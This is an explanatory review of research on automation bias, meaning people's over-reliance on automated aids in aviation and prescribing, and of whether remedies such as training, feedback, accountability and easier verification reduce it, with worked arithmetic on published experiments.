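# Do Training, Explanation and Other Remedies Reduce Automation Bias?

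## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice, or to take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking for oneself. An aid here means any system, AI or not, that gives a person advice, alerts or a proposed answer, such as a cockpit computer that announces faults, prescribing software that warns of a dangerous drug, or a language model that suggests a diagnosis. Psychologists first described the bias in aviation, and researchers later found it in medicine and other fields.

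In *Automation bias*, a review focused on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) noted that most research shows clinicians perform better overall when they use software that advises them. But an imperfect aid also causes errors that people would not have made without it. Researchers have proposed to reduce those errors by training people, explaining the aid's advice, making people answer before they see it, or holding them accountable for the outcome, and experiments on these remedies have had conflicting results. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review, Lyell and Coiera (2017) linked automation bias to the cognitive load of the task, meaning the demand it places on working memory, and suggested that remedies might do better to reduce that load. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the experiments measure.

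### Two kinds of error, and complacency

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied pilots and simulated flight in the 1990s, defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) adopted this wording in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with medical students, and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring algorithms, quotes it as the formal definition.

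The short cut leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error by acting on wrong advice from the aid. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, published in 2026, applies the same distinction to therapists who consult AI systems. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka counts it as a commission error both when people never check the advice and when they follow it although other information contradicts it. Human-factors researchers call it "looking but not seeing" when someone opens the contradicting information and accepts the wrong advice anyway. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some participants did this, which is a problem for any remedy that only gets people to look at the information.

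Automation complacency, a related idea with a separate history, means insufficient monitoring of an automated aid. Researchers usually measure it by how little a person checks. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both literatures and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays the central part in both. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

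Automation bias is defined as a mental process, which nobody can observe directly. Some experimenters therefore measure verification, meaning whether and for how long people compare the aid's output with other information. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of AI-based hiring, recorded the seconds participants spent on each level of information, their clicks and the pages they visited. Such measures can give opposite answers about which group checked more. On the first task, participants who had heard about possible system errors spent an average of 121 seconds on one level, compared with 234 seconds in the control group, but clicked slightly more often there (33 times against 28), although individuals varied a great deal.

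Other experimenters count wrong decisions, a measure closer to what hospitals and airlines care about. But people also make mistakes without automation, so the count means little unless it is compared with how often they err when working unaided.

### The basic experiment

The most complete design compares performance on the same kind of task with correct advice, with wrong advice and with no aid (the unaided baseline). The difference between the baseline and performance with wrong advice measures the harm the aid does when it fails, and the difference between the baseline and performance with correct advice measures its benefit when it works.

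In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while pressing buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to press. Of the 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students with the monitor knew it could make mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

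Of the six unannounced events, the aided students missed an average of 2.44, while the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Skitka could not give a matching figure for the unaided students because they had no instructions to follow.

Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 of the 100 events right against 83.68 for the unaided students. Skitka's averages imply that the aided students got about eleven more right across the 88 events the monitor handled properly and about six fewer across the other twelve. On average, they guessed that the monitor announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so people can rely too heavily on an aid even while underestimating it.

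The harm from automation bias is easy to overstate when a study doesn't also test people without the aid. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These differences combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so we can't tell from them how the same radiologists would have done alone. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

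### The e-prescribing experiment

Lyell and colleagues ran all three conditions with 120 medical students in the final two years of Australian degrees. Each student worked through nine scenarios in a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe, only one of which was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine dangerous prescriptions as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

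Each student completed nine scenarios, three with correct alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three with no alerts. In the correct scenarios, the software raised an alert when the student entered the dangerous medicine and no other. In the incorrect scenarios, it did not flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one. In the scenarios without alerts, students knew that nothing was checking their work. Students could respond to an alert by removing the medicine or by giving a reason for overriding the alert, and they had easy access to a standard drug reference throughout.

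An omission error meant failing to catch the dangerous medicine when the aid gave no alert. A commission error meant leaving out a safe medicine because of a false alarm. For comparison, the researchers also counted how often students left out a safe medicine when no alert had appeared. The names can be confusing because a student who makes an omission error prescribes something, while one who makes a commission error withholds something. The names refer to how the aid failed, by silence or by bad advice, and not to whether the person acted.

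| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors (share of scenarios) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Commission errors (share of scenarios) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| All prescribing errors (count) | 320 | 132 | 597 |
| Scenarios analysed | 324 | 338 | 356 |

The paper describes the rise in omission errors as "28.7% more", which is a difference in percentage points (77.8 minus 49.1). In relative terms, the students missed nearly 60% more dangerous medicines than they did with no alerts. The 56.9% for commission errors is also a difference in percentage points. Elsewhere the paper uses relative percentages, such as when it reports that incorrect alerts increased total errors by 86.6%, so readers can easily misinterpret the figures when comparing them.

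Students who knew they had no alerts still missed about half of the dangerous medicines. Roughly five in every eight omission errors under incorrect alerts would therefore be expected from these students without alerts, and only the excess counts as evidence of automation bias. Students rarely withheld a safe medicine unprompted, but they did so in almost two-thirds of the scenarios with a false alarm, so most of these commission errors do count as evidence of the bias. The increases in both kinds of error were statistically significant in short, long and interrupted scenarios, and neither length nor interruption had a detectable effect on the bias.

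The researchers told every student that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check them in the drug reference, and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed. A large bias remained despite this simple remedy. Because every student received the same instructions, the experiment cannot show how much they helped.

Some students also under-relied on the alerts, meaning they rejected correct advice. The 8.3% of omission errors under correct alerts came from students who saw the warning about a dangerous medicine and overrode it, often because the patient already took the drug or had a condition that called for it.

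### How often the aid has to be right

Correct alerts removed 188 errors from the unaided total, and incorrect alerts added 277. An aid that is wrong too often will therefore do more harm than good, and the paper's totals allow a rough estimate of where the line falls. Lyell and colleagues do not make this calculation; what follows is arithmetic on their figures. Let *p* be the share of scenarios in which the alerts are correct. The aid breaks even when the expected number of errors equals the unaided number:

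132*p* + 597(1 − *p*) = 320

This gives *p* = 277/465, so if the alerts were correct in fewer than about 60% of scenarios, these students would have made fewer errors without them.

The estimate is rough and depends on how errors are counted. The three totals come from unequal numbers of scenarios, because the researchers dropped those in which a planned interruption never occurred. Using errors per scenario instead (0.99 with no alerts, 0.39 with correct alerts and 1.68 with incorrect ones) lowers the break-even point to about 54%. The totals also include errors unrelated to the alerts, mostly in copying out the prescription. Students made fewer of these with both correct and incorrect alerts, so including them makes the aid look more effective. Counting only omission and commission errors raises the break-even point to about 67%.

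Every incorrect scenario contained both a missed error and a false alarm. A real aid will often make only one of these mistakes at a time and so do less damage. On omission errors alone, the alerts would have to be right in only about 41% of scenarios to match the unaided students. Correct alerts did little to offset the harm from false alarms, because students with correct alerts withheld safe medicines only two percentage points less often than students with no alerts, while false alarms raised the rate by 57 points.

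The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way however good the aid is, which is probably wrong. Lyell and colleagues point out that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, so each failure of a better aid may do more harm. But this effect is limited. If the students had made both errors in every incorrect scenario, the break-even point for omission and commission errors would have risen to about 77%, so an aid that is right 95% of the time would still have helped them.

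A break-even point depends on the people and the task. Students who miss half the errors on their own, for example, have a lot to gain from almost any aid. For diagnostic aids more generally, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect ...* puts a threshold at around 75% reliability, and adds that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

### When a remedy counts as a success

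A successful remedy lowers over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong advice, without a matching rise in under-reliance. It should also make people's final decisions more accurate than those of unaided people, the aid alone, or both. Which comparison matters most depends on the decision being made. A hospital considering switching off its alerts needs to know how accurate its doctors are without them. A hospital deciding whether doctors should review the software's output at all needs to know whether they are more accurate than the software alone when they do.

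The two experiments gave different results on these tests. Skitka's aided students got 88.67 events out of 100 right, which was better than the unaided students but about the same as the monitor alone, which handled 88 correctly. They had accurate gauges and a map with which they could have corrected all twelve of the monitor's failures. The medical students did better than their software would have done alone, but worse than they did without it. Across the correct and incorrect alerts together, they made about 78 omission and commission errors per 100 scenarios. Following the software exactly would have produced 100 errors, because it was wrong in half of those scenarios and made two errors each time. With no alerts, the students made about 56.

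When an aid is more reliable than the person using it, the pair usually does better than the person alone but worse than if the person had always followed the aid, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect ...*. Under-reliance can account for much of the shortfall. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made a series of two-way judgements with an aid sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time if it favoured neither response. They used it so poorly that their performance was close to the least efficient of the models the researchers had chosen for comparison, and well below the efficiency of two people working together. A remedy that makes such people more suspicious of the aid would worsen their under-reliance.

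A remedy can reduce over-reliance and still do harm. Suppose, for example, that an aid answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, while people working alone get 70. Because the questions are yes-or-no, anyone who rejects the aid's answer gives the opposite one.

| | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Right answers rejected, of 80 | 4 | 16 |
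| Final decisions correct, of 100 | 80 | 76 |

The remedy halves over-reliance, from 80% of the wrong answers to 40%. But it also makes people warier of everything the aid tells them, so they reject a fifth of its right answers, and their overall accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. That is still better than they would do alone, but worse than the aid. An experiment that looked only at the 20 questions the aid gets wrong would show a clear success.

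The trade-off can be put in general terms for questions of this kind. If *r* is the share of cases in which the aid is right, *o* the rate of over-reliance and *u* the rate of under-reliance, then

accuracy = *r*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *o*)

A remedy that reduces over-reliance (*o*) but increases under-reliance (*u*) improves accuracy only if *o* falls by more than *r*/(1 − *r*) times the rise in *u*, where *r* is the proportion of the time that the aid is right. For each percentage point that under-reliance rises, over-reliance has to fall by more than four points if the aid is right 80% of the time, and by more than 19 points if it is right 95% of the time.

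## Lyell and Coiera's case against the proposed remedies

Goddard and colleagues listed five remedies in a review that went online in 2011 and into print in 2012, several years before Lyell and Coiera published theirs. When introducing an aid, an organisation can train people to use it and stress that they are accountable for the decision. The aid's designer can change where the advice appears on the screen, attach an updated confidence level to each piece of advice, or have the aid supply information instead of recommending an action.

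The review covered 74 papers and concluded that automation bias "appears to be a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields". *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* quotes this conclusion in discussing decisions by public bodies. There was much weaker evidence that anything reduces the bias.

### The evidence for each remedy

Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), presents that evidence in a version of the review. She estimated from the pooled studies that wrong advice made an incorrect decision 26% more likely than no advice did. In four papers, people abandoned a correct answer for the aid's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. For most of the remedies, she had one to three studies.

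Goddard cites one paper as evidence that training helps people recognise an aid's mistakes, particularly wrong advice. She contrasts it with an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (2001), which she knew through Parasuraman and Manzey's review and which implied that training made no difference. She found the case for training clearer where the problem was complacency. She suggests this is because experience of an aid may teach people how often it fails, which helps them decide how closely to monitor it. To resist wrong advice, they also have to see the risk in accepting it and check it.

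The studies of accountability conflicted too. In two of them, people became more vigilant and made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable. In another, the experimenters' instructions had no effect, but people who felt accountable anyway made fewer errors. That last result is weak support for a remedy, because those people were not assigned to feel accountable and may have been more careful to begin with.

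The design remedies had even less evidence to support them. Berner and colleagues (2003) found that people were more likely to change their answer to match advice displayed prominently on the screen, including wrong advice. Yet when Singh and colleagues (1997) moved an automated monitoring task to the centre of the display, people monitored it no better. McGuirl (2006) found that people relied on an aid more appropriately when it gave a new confidence level with each piece of advice than when it gave one fixed level for the whole system. Sarter (2001) suggested that an imperfect aid misleads people less when it reports the state of a system than when it tells them what to do. A command lets people skip a step in their own decision, so they may rely on it too heavily when short of time.

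Goddard drew firmer conclusions than these studies allow. She concluded that accountability and training improve appropriate reliance, and in her next chapter she wrote of "strong evidence" for training, although she had just described one paper in favour and one against. She also noted that few studies had set out to examine how inaccurate advice affects decisions, and that they rarely stated how accurate the aid was. Without that figure, we can't tell whether a remedy that makes people warier of an aid improves their decisions overall.

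### From multitasking to the difficulty of checking

Lyell and Coiera wanted to know which tasks produce automation bias, and in particular whether it depends on doing several things at once. They did not set out to rank these remedies. They searched nine databases for work from 1983 to 2015, found 890 papers and kept 40, only six of them in health care.

Lyell and Coiera only included studies that evaluated people doing a task with an aid and reported the resulting errors. Participants also had to be able to check the aid and do the task by hand. This limited the review to cases where people had a real choice, since someone who can't check an aid isn't using it as a substitute for checking. Lyell and Coiera then grouped the tasks, noted which ones people did alongside others, and rated each for verification complexity, meaning how demanding it is to check whether the aid is right.

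Lyell and Coiera start from the view, which prevailed among human-factors researchers, that automation bias occurs only in multitasking. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports one of the experiments cited for this view. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated monitor checked for system malfunctions. The monitor caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. People with the constant monitor were substantially worse at noticing when it failed.

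If competition for attention fully explained automation bias, a faulty aid would rarely mislead a doctor considering a single patient without distractions, and the obvious remedy would be to give people fewer things to do at once.

But Lyell and Coiera also found the bias in single tasks. These tasks typically involved diagnosis, not monitoring, and had high verification complexity. A person can check an engine temperature alarm by glancing at the gauge, but to check a suggested diagnosis they may have to review the patient's history and test results and consider alternatives.

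The bias did not appear in every task. Lyell and colleagues took this as a sign that something about the task puts people at risk, and proposed that the risk depends on how hard it is to verify the aid. They added that complexity seems to accumulate across tasks done at the same time. On this account, either one hard check or several easy ones at once can overload a person. Multitasking would then be just one source of cognitive load, and the older experiments would still fit the account.

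Lyell and Coiera also argued that without an agreed, systematic way of studying complexity, researchers could neither build a common theory of the bias nor easily design effective interventions. Some researchers defined a task's complexity by the demands it places on the user, while others measured difficulty by the share of people who get the answer right. If a training course works in one experiment and fails in another, and both experimenters call their task "complex", the course may be unreliable, or the second task may have been much harder to check.

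Lyell and Coiera tentatively suggested that remedies should reduce cognitive load. Their review gives a reason to try this but doesn't show that it works, because it compared tasks, not remedies. Diagnosis differs from monitoring in many ways besides the difficulty of checking. For instance, it requires different knowledge, and people doing it usually respond to explicit advice, whereas people monitoring a system often have to notice that an alert is missing. Any of these differences could contribute to the pattern Lyell and Coiera found.

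Experiments that varied the task directly have had mixed results. In the e-prescribing experiment, the simpler scenarios contained six pieces of information and the more complex ones 17, yet the complex ones produced no more automation bias, contrary to what Lyell and colleagues had expected. They noted that students without alerts missed nearly as many dangerous medicines in the simple scenarios (45.8%) as in the complex ones (48.3%), so the extra information may not have made the task much harder. We can therefore learn little about load from this result. A 2007 experiment by Xu is a bigger problem for the theory that load increases automation bias. Goddard reports that participants performed better on harder trials, which suggested that the difficulty had made them less complacent and led them to inspect the data more closely. Moderate difficulty may make people more careful, even if greater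 difficulty overwhelms them.

If load does drive the bias, many of the proposed remedies have a drawback because they add to that load. For example, an instruction to double-check every alert gives a busy doctor more to do, and may leave less attention for the checks that matter. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) concluded that designers should make verification easier without adding to people's workload or losing the benefits of correct alerts. This is a narrower and more difficult goal than getting people to check more.

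### The claim of "little success"

The review can be confused with a blunter verdict published in the same month. In their paper on the e-prescribing experiment, Lyell, Coiera and five other researchers state that interventions against automation bias "have had little success". In the abstract they call the success of interventions that focus on verification "limited", but in the discussion they refer to "the lack of successful interventions". These claims differ, since a remedy with limited success has still done some good.

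They cite three studies for the claim: an experiment on accountability by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), one on context-related reliability by Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), and one on performance feedback by Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2010). They then list interventions aimed specifically at verification: exposing people to an aid's failures (Bahner and colleagues, 2008), and training people about the bias and prompting them to verify (a 2001 experiment by Mosier and colleagues).

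The accountability experiment is a surprising choice because, as *Check the box!* notes, accountability can reduce the bias. Bahner and colleagues also had some success, because people who had practised with the aid's failures checked it more. Mosier and colleagues' experiment supports the claim more strongly, since crews did no better than individuals and training seems to have made no difference.

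An aid may be dependable in some conditions and fail often in others. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, took up the promising idea that people who know which conditions are risky can check mainly in those, instead of checking evenly or not at all. This should appeal to anyone worried about cognitive load, because it asks people to check selectively and not just to check more.

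Bagheri and Jamieson's title indicates that they were interested in both whether people detect the automation's failures and how they scan the display. People can look at a failure without seeing it, so a remedy could improve scanning without improving detection, and that wouldn't make anything safer. A remedy that improved detection would succeed even if scanning stayed the same. Lyell and colleagues cite the study without giving either result, so the citation alone doesn't show whether the remedy failed or only fell short.

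### The feedback experiment

The feedback study shows how much can depend on the choice of statistical test. For *Performance Feedback, Mental Workload and Monitoring Efficiency*, Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2010) recruited 20 students at Banaras Hindu University in India who had never used a flight simulator. The students steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engines and caught 87.5% of malfunctions. The researchers warned the students that the routine was not fully reliable and told them to monitor it and press the right key if it failed.

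After ten minutes of practice, each student completed two 30-minute sessions, which the paper describes as before and after feedback. The researchers randomly assigned ten students to be told they were succeeding and ten to be told they were failing. They expected success feedback to help monitoring more than failure feedback.

| Malfunctions detected | First session | Second session | Change in percentage points |
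|---|---|---|---|
| Success feedback | 80.5% | 67.1% | −13.3 |
| Failure feedback | 83.5% | 48.4% | −35.2 |

Both groups got worse, but the group with failure feedback got much worse. Singh and colleagues nevertheless concluded that feedback had no effect on monitoring. They relied on the main effect of feedback, which compares the two groups' averages over the whole experiment (73.8% against 66.0%) and was not statistically significant. But half of the data in those averages came from before the students had received any feedback.

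A better test is whether the two groups changed by different amounts from one session to the next. Singh and colleagues also ran this test, and the result was significant (*F* = 4.67, against a threshold of 4.41). They attributed this to the steep fall in detection over the sessions, but a fall that both groups shared can't explain why one group fell by 22 points more. The difference was also in the direction they had predicted.

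The result is still fragile. Each group had only ten students, so one or two inattentive people could produce a large difference. Scores in the second session also varied so much that its 19-point gap would not be significant by itself. The published averages and standard deviations give a *t* value of about 1.85, below the 2.10 required for significance.

The experiment also had no group without feedback. The students' detection may have fallen over the hour because they were tired or had grown used to the automation, and success feedback may have slowed the fall. Alternatively, success feedback may have done nothing while failure feedback discouraged people. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for using feedback as a remedy.

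This was probably not the kind of feedback that would help. Students were told at random that they were succeeding or failing, so they can't have learned much from it about how well they were monitoring. A useful system would point out the particular malfunctions a person had missed. However, Singh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Singh, Hilburn and Parasuraman (1999), which found no significant effect of feedback given during the task. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, a review of research on complacency and workload, also reports that extended training did not improve monitoring in multitask settings, and that varying the type of feedback did not reduce workload.

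These results give the pessimistic view some support, but they come from people monitoring automation while doing other tasks, where human-factors researchers had always expected trouble. Lyell and Coiera's review drew attention to the bias in single diagnostic tasks, where people have to weigh an aid's advice. We can learn little about what would help there from people's failure to keep watching a gauge.

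### Reducing the bias without eliminating it

Parasuraman and Manzey had been as pessimistic as Lyell and his colleagues, concluding in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This can be true even if training reduces the bias a good deal, because preventing a bias means removing it altogether.

A partial remedy could still be useful. In the e-prescribing experiment, incorrect alerts raised omission errors from 49.1% to 77.8%. If a remedy removed half of that increase and had no other effect, students would still miss about 63% of the dangerous medicines when the alerts failed, so it would not have prevented automation bias. But they would catch about 14 more dangerous medicines in every 100 such scenarios, and a hospital would probably want that if the remedy were cheap.

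The pessimists have a stronger case on the quality of the evidence. Lyell and Coiera found large discrepancies in how studies reported the bias, and a shortage of statistical tests against a control condition. These problems make it as hard to show that a remedy fails as to show that it works. In a study without an unaided baseline, a training course might remove most of the bias and still look like a failure because the remaining errors came from people's poor knowledge of the task.

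The five studies behind the claim of "little success" tested different interventions, some of which had some success, and the feedback study was too small to rule out a useful effect. They therefore don't support a general conclusion about remedies. The argument about cognitive load is more interesting, because it predicts that remedies that make checking easier should work better than those that only urge people to check more. The review included no direct test of that prediction, and only six of its 40 studies were in health care, so it offers hospitals limited guidance.

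Its search also ended in 2015, years before language models came into wide use. A prescribing alert gives a short warning that a doctor can look up in a drug reference. A language model can give a diagnosis with several paragraphs of reasons, which may help a reader check the answer or may simply persuade them. Experiments with alarms and alerts can't show which happens more often.

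## How the difficulty of checking shapes the bias

Lyell and Coiera use the term "verification complexity" for how demanding it is to check an aid. It increases when a person has to find more information, and more so when they have to hold several pieces in mind at once to judge. In an experiment described by Lyell and colleagues, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people monitor a system for readings outside the normal range, using an easy and a hard version of the same check. In the easy version, people read dials with the critical regions marked, so they could see at a glance if something was wrong. In the hard version, they read raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four types of reading. They performed worse with the numbers.

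Verification complexity differs from task difficulty, because a difficult task can have an easy check. It can take minutes to find the nine-letter word in a jumble of letters, but only a second to confirm a suggested one. Verification complexity also differs from workload, which covers everything a person is doing at the time. A pilot in a storm has a heavy workload but can still check an engine alarm by looking at one gauge. Bailey and Scerbo's displays don't separate verification complexity from difficulty, because raw numbers would also make the monitoring harder for someone with no automation.

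The same aid can be easy to check in some cases and hard in others. When the prescribing software in Lyell and colleagues' experiment raised an alert, it named the medicine and the supposed problem, so a student could check the alert by opening one entry in the drug reference. When it raised no alert, a student had to check every medicine on the list to confirm that nothing was wrong, which meant doing the whole task unaided.

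### When a check is worth making

Some simple algebra shows why people might skip a hard check. Let *r* be the share of cases in which the aid is right, *L* the cost of acting on an error, *c* the cost of a check in time and effort, and *d* the chance that a check exposes an error when there is one. A person who never checks loses (1 − *r*)*L* per case on average. A person who always checks loses *c* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)*L*, because they pay for every check and still miss some errors. Checking therefore pays when

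(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

A check is worth at most the chance that the aid is wrong, multiplied by the share of errors the check exposes and the harm an error does. Suppose an error does 100 units of harm and a check exposes 80% of errors. A check is then worth up to 8 units if the aid is right 90% of the time, but only 1.6 units if it is right 98% of the time. If the effort of each check is equivalent to three units of harm, a person should check only the less accurate aid.

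By this calculation, some of what experimenters count as automation bias is sensible. Over 1,000 cases, checking an aid that is 98% accurate would take 3,000 units and save 1,600. A person who trusts the aid will follow all 20 of its wrong answers, and an experimenter who looked only at those 20 cases would see a serious bias.

But people can only act on what they believe about the aid, and experimenters often mislead them. Lyell and colleagues told their students that the alerts were highly accurate, but in half of the scenarios with alerts, the alerts were wrong. With the same figures for *d* and *L*, a student who took "highly accurate" to mean 95% would have valued a check at 4 units, when it was actually worth 40.

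The inequality also leaves out the risk that a check leads someone to reject advice that was right. Suppose this happens in 2% of the cases where the aid is right, and each wrong rejection loses 100 units. The value of a check then falls from 8 units to 6.2 with the 90% aid. With the 98% aid it falls below zero, so checking would do harm even if it took no effort. This is one way a remedy that gets people to check more can make their decisions worse.

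Each of the proposed remedies tries to change a different part of the calculation.

| Remedy | What it tries to change |
|---|---|
| Warnings and practice with failures | The person's estimate of *r*, which may be too high |
| Training in how to check | *d*, by making people better at spotting errors |
| Accountability | *L*, by making the person bear more of the cost of an error |
| Explanations | *c* and *d*, if they show people where to look |
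| Clearer displays | *c*, by putting the evidence within easy reach |
| Answering before seeing the advice | When people pay *c*, since they have to do much of the work first |

An explanation can also raise a person's estimate of *r* by making the advice sound convincing, which would lead them to check less.

Confidence levels work differently because they let *r* vary from case to case. An aid might be right 90% of the time overall, but 98% of the time in four-fifths of cases and 58% in the rest. If people can't tell these two groups apart, a check is worth 8 units in every case. If the aid marks the uncertain cases, a check is worth 33.6 units in those and 1.6 in the others, so people can check only the marked fifth and still catch most of the errors.

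Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of engaging with a task against those of relying on the AI, and tested this in experiments on explanations. The inequality simplifies that idea.

### Whether people calculate at all

A bias need not be a calculated choice, and Mosier and Skitka define automation bias as a mental shortcut. In their 2019 analysis, Lyell and colleagues favour a "cognitive miser" account, in which people prefer quick, good-enough thinking to slower, more accurate thinking. A cognitive miser avoids effort by habit, and may do so even when a check would clearly be worth the effort.

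The results of Skitka's flight simulation are hard to explain as a calculation about whether checking was worthwhile. Her students underestimated the monitor's reliability, so by their own estimate they had about three times as much reason to check for missed events as they really did. They still missed over a third of the events it failed to announce. Their trust in the monitor can't explain this, although checking did take attention away from steering.

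The two accounts imply different remedies. If people weigh whether checking is worth the effort, then telling them the aid's true error rate or raising the stakes should change how much they check. If they skip checks out of habit or inattention, new information may do little, and changing the display or building the check into the procedure might work better. Both accounts predict that people will check more when checking is easier, so evidence of that effect can't show which account is right.

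### Harder prescribing scenarios

Lyell and his colleagues could test the role of complexity with data from their e-prescribing experiment. Any medicine in a scenario could conflict with another medicine or with some other fact about the patient, such as an allergy or a test result. A simple scenario, with three medicines and three other facts, therefore had 12 pairs to check, while a complex one, with eight medicines and nine other facts, had 100.

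The bias did not increase. These figures, derived from Lyell and colleagues' results, measure how many more errors students made with incorrect alerts than with no alerts.

| Increase in errors, in percentage points | Simple scenarios | Complex scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicines missed | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| Safe medicines withheld | 65.8 | 51.7 |

If anything, the bias was smaller in the complex scenarios. Part of the drop in the second row came from the unaided students, who withheld the safe medicine in 12.5% of complex scenarios and 3.3% of simple ones. Complexity made no other significant difference to errors. With incorrect alerts, both kinds of error were slightly, but not significantly, less common in the complex scenarios.

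Later analyses by Lyell and colleagues count against their suggestion that the extra information had not made the task much harder. In 2018, they reported that the students found the complex scenarios significantly more demanding. In 2019, they found that complexity also changed how the students checked. Students who opened the drug reference spent 33.6% of their time on it in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones.

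Students spent a smaller share of their time reading the reference in complex scenarios, but a similar number of seconds. The median simple scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds and the median complex one 5 minutes 25 seconds. Applying the percentages to these times gives about 55 seconds of reading in a simple scenario and 63 seconds in a complex one, or roughly 18 and eight seconds for each medicine. These estimates are crude because the medians include scenarios in which students never opened the reference. Still, it looks as if the students were willing to spend a fixed amount of time on checking and spread it more thinly when there was more to check.

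Oddly, less thorough checking did not lead to more errors. Lyell and colleagues suggest that both kinds of scenario may already have been complex enough to produce the full bias. That is possible, but it explains away the result of their only test of the theory. A better test would include a check so easy that the theory predicts almost no bias.

The alerts provide a rough test of the role of verification complexity. Students could check an alert in a single reference entry, but had to go through the whole list to confirm that no alert was missing. If complexity were the main cause of the bias, false alarms should have misled fewer students than missing alerts did. Across the whole experiment, however, the easier check gave no more protection. False alarms led students to withhold 61% of the safe medicines they would otherwise have prescribed, while missing alerts led them to miss 56% of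 the dangerous medicines they would otherwise have caught.

This comparison is confounded too. An explicit warning attracts more attention than the lack of one. A student in doubt may also think it safer to withhold a medicine than to prescribe it, and so have less reason to check the alarm. The comparison still counts against the expectation that an easy check is enough.

Lyell and colleagues discuss a similar result from a 2014 experiment that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt ran with general practitioners. A panel of practitioners had graded the prescribing scenarios by difficulty. Unaided doctors did significantly worse on the difficult scenarios than on the medium ones, so difficulty clearly varied, but it had no effect on commission errors. However, the panel graded how hard the scenarios were to answer, not how hard the advice was to verify.

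### Students who checked less made more errors

The 2019 analysis by Lyell and colleagues gives more support to the idea that checking matters. They used the software's logs to see whether each student had opened the reference entry for the medicine in question. Students who had not were more likely to obey a false alarm, and more likely to miss a dangerous medicine when the software raised no alert. Eleven of the 120 students never opened the reference, and 34 used it in every scenario.

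Students also checked less when they had the software. Those who used the reference spent 34% of their time on it when they had no alerts, 26.6% with incorrect alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. The alerts reduced checking most where this did the most harm, on the dangerous medicine when the software failed to flag it. Fewer students opened the entry for that medicine than when they had no alerts. When the software did flag it, they opened the entry about as often as they did unaided.

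Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused the errors. The experiment can't establish this, because the students chose how much to check. A conscientious student, or one who already suspected a particular drug, would probably open the reference and also get the answer right. The differences in reading time were also small. Students who missed a dangerous medicine spent 24.7% of their time on the reference, compared with 28.4% for those who caught it, a difference of about 12 seconds in a typical complex scenario.

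### Reducing load and increasing effort

In a 2018 analysis, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera asked whether high cognitive load causes automation bias. They found that students who made omission errors reported significantly lower load than those who didn't, and that load made no difference to commission errors. These results don't support Lyell and Coiera's suggestion, a year earlier, that remedies might focus on reducing cognitive load.

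"Cognitive load" can mean the demand that a task makes or the effort that a person puts in. Two students can report very different loads for the same scenario because one works through the drug reference and the other clicks through the list. Lyell and colleagues interpreted the 2018 result in the second sense, concluding that the students who made omission errors had devoted fewer cognitive resources to the task. On this reading, their load was low because they didn't check, and it doesn't follow that a harder task would have made them more careful.

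This removes most of the contradiction, but it also means that load is a poor measure of whether a remedy has worked. If an aid is right 95% of the time, a check is worth 4 units of effort on the earlier figures. If a check takes 5 units, a sensible person skips it. If a better display cuts that to 3, the same person now checks, so their effort rises from zero to 3 units even though the check has become easier. A hospital that surveyed its doctors afterwards might find that they felt busier and wrongly conclude that the display had failed.

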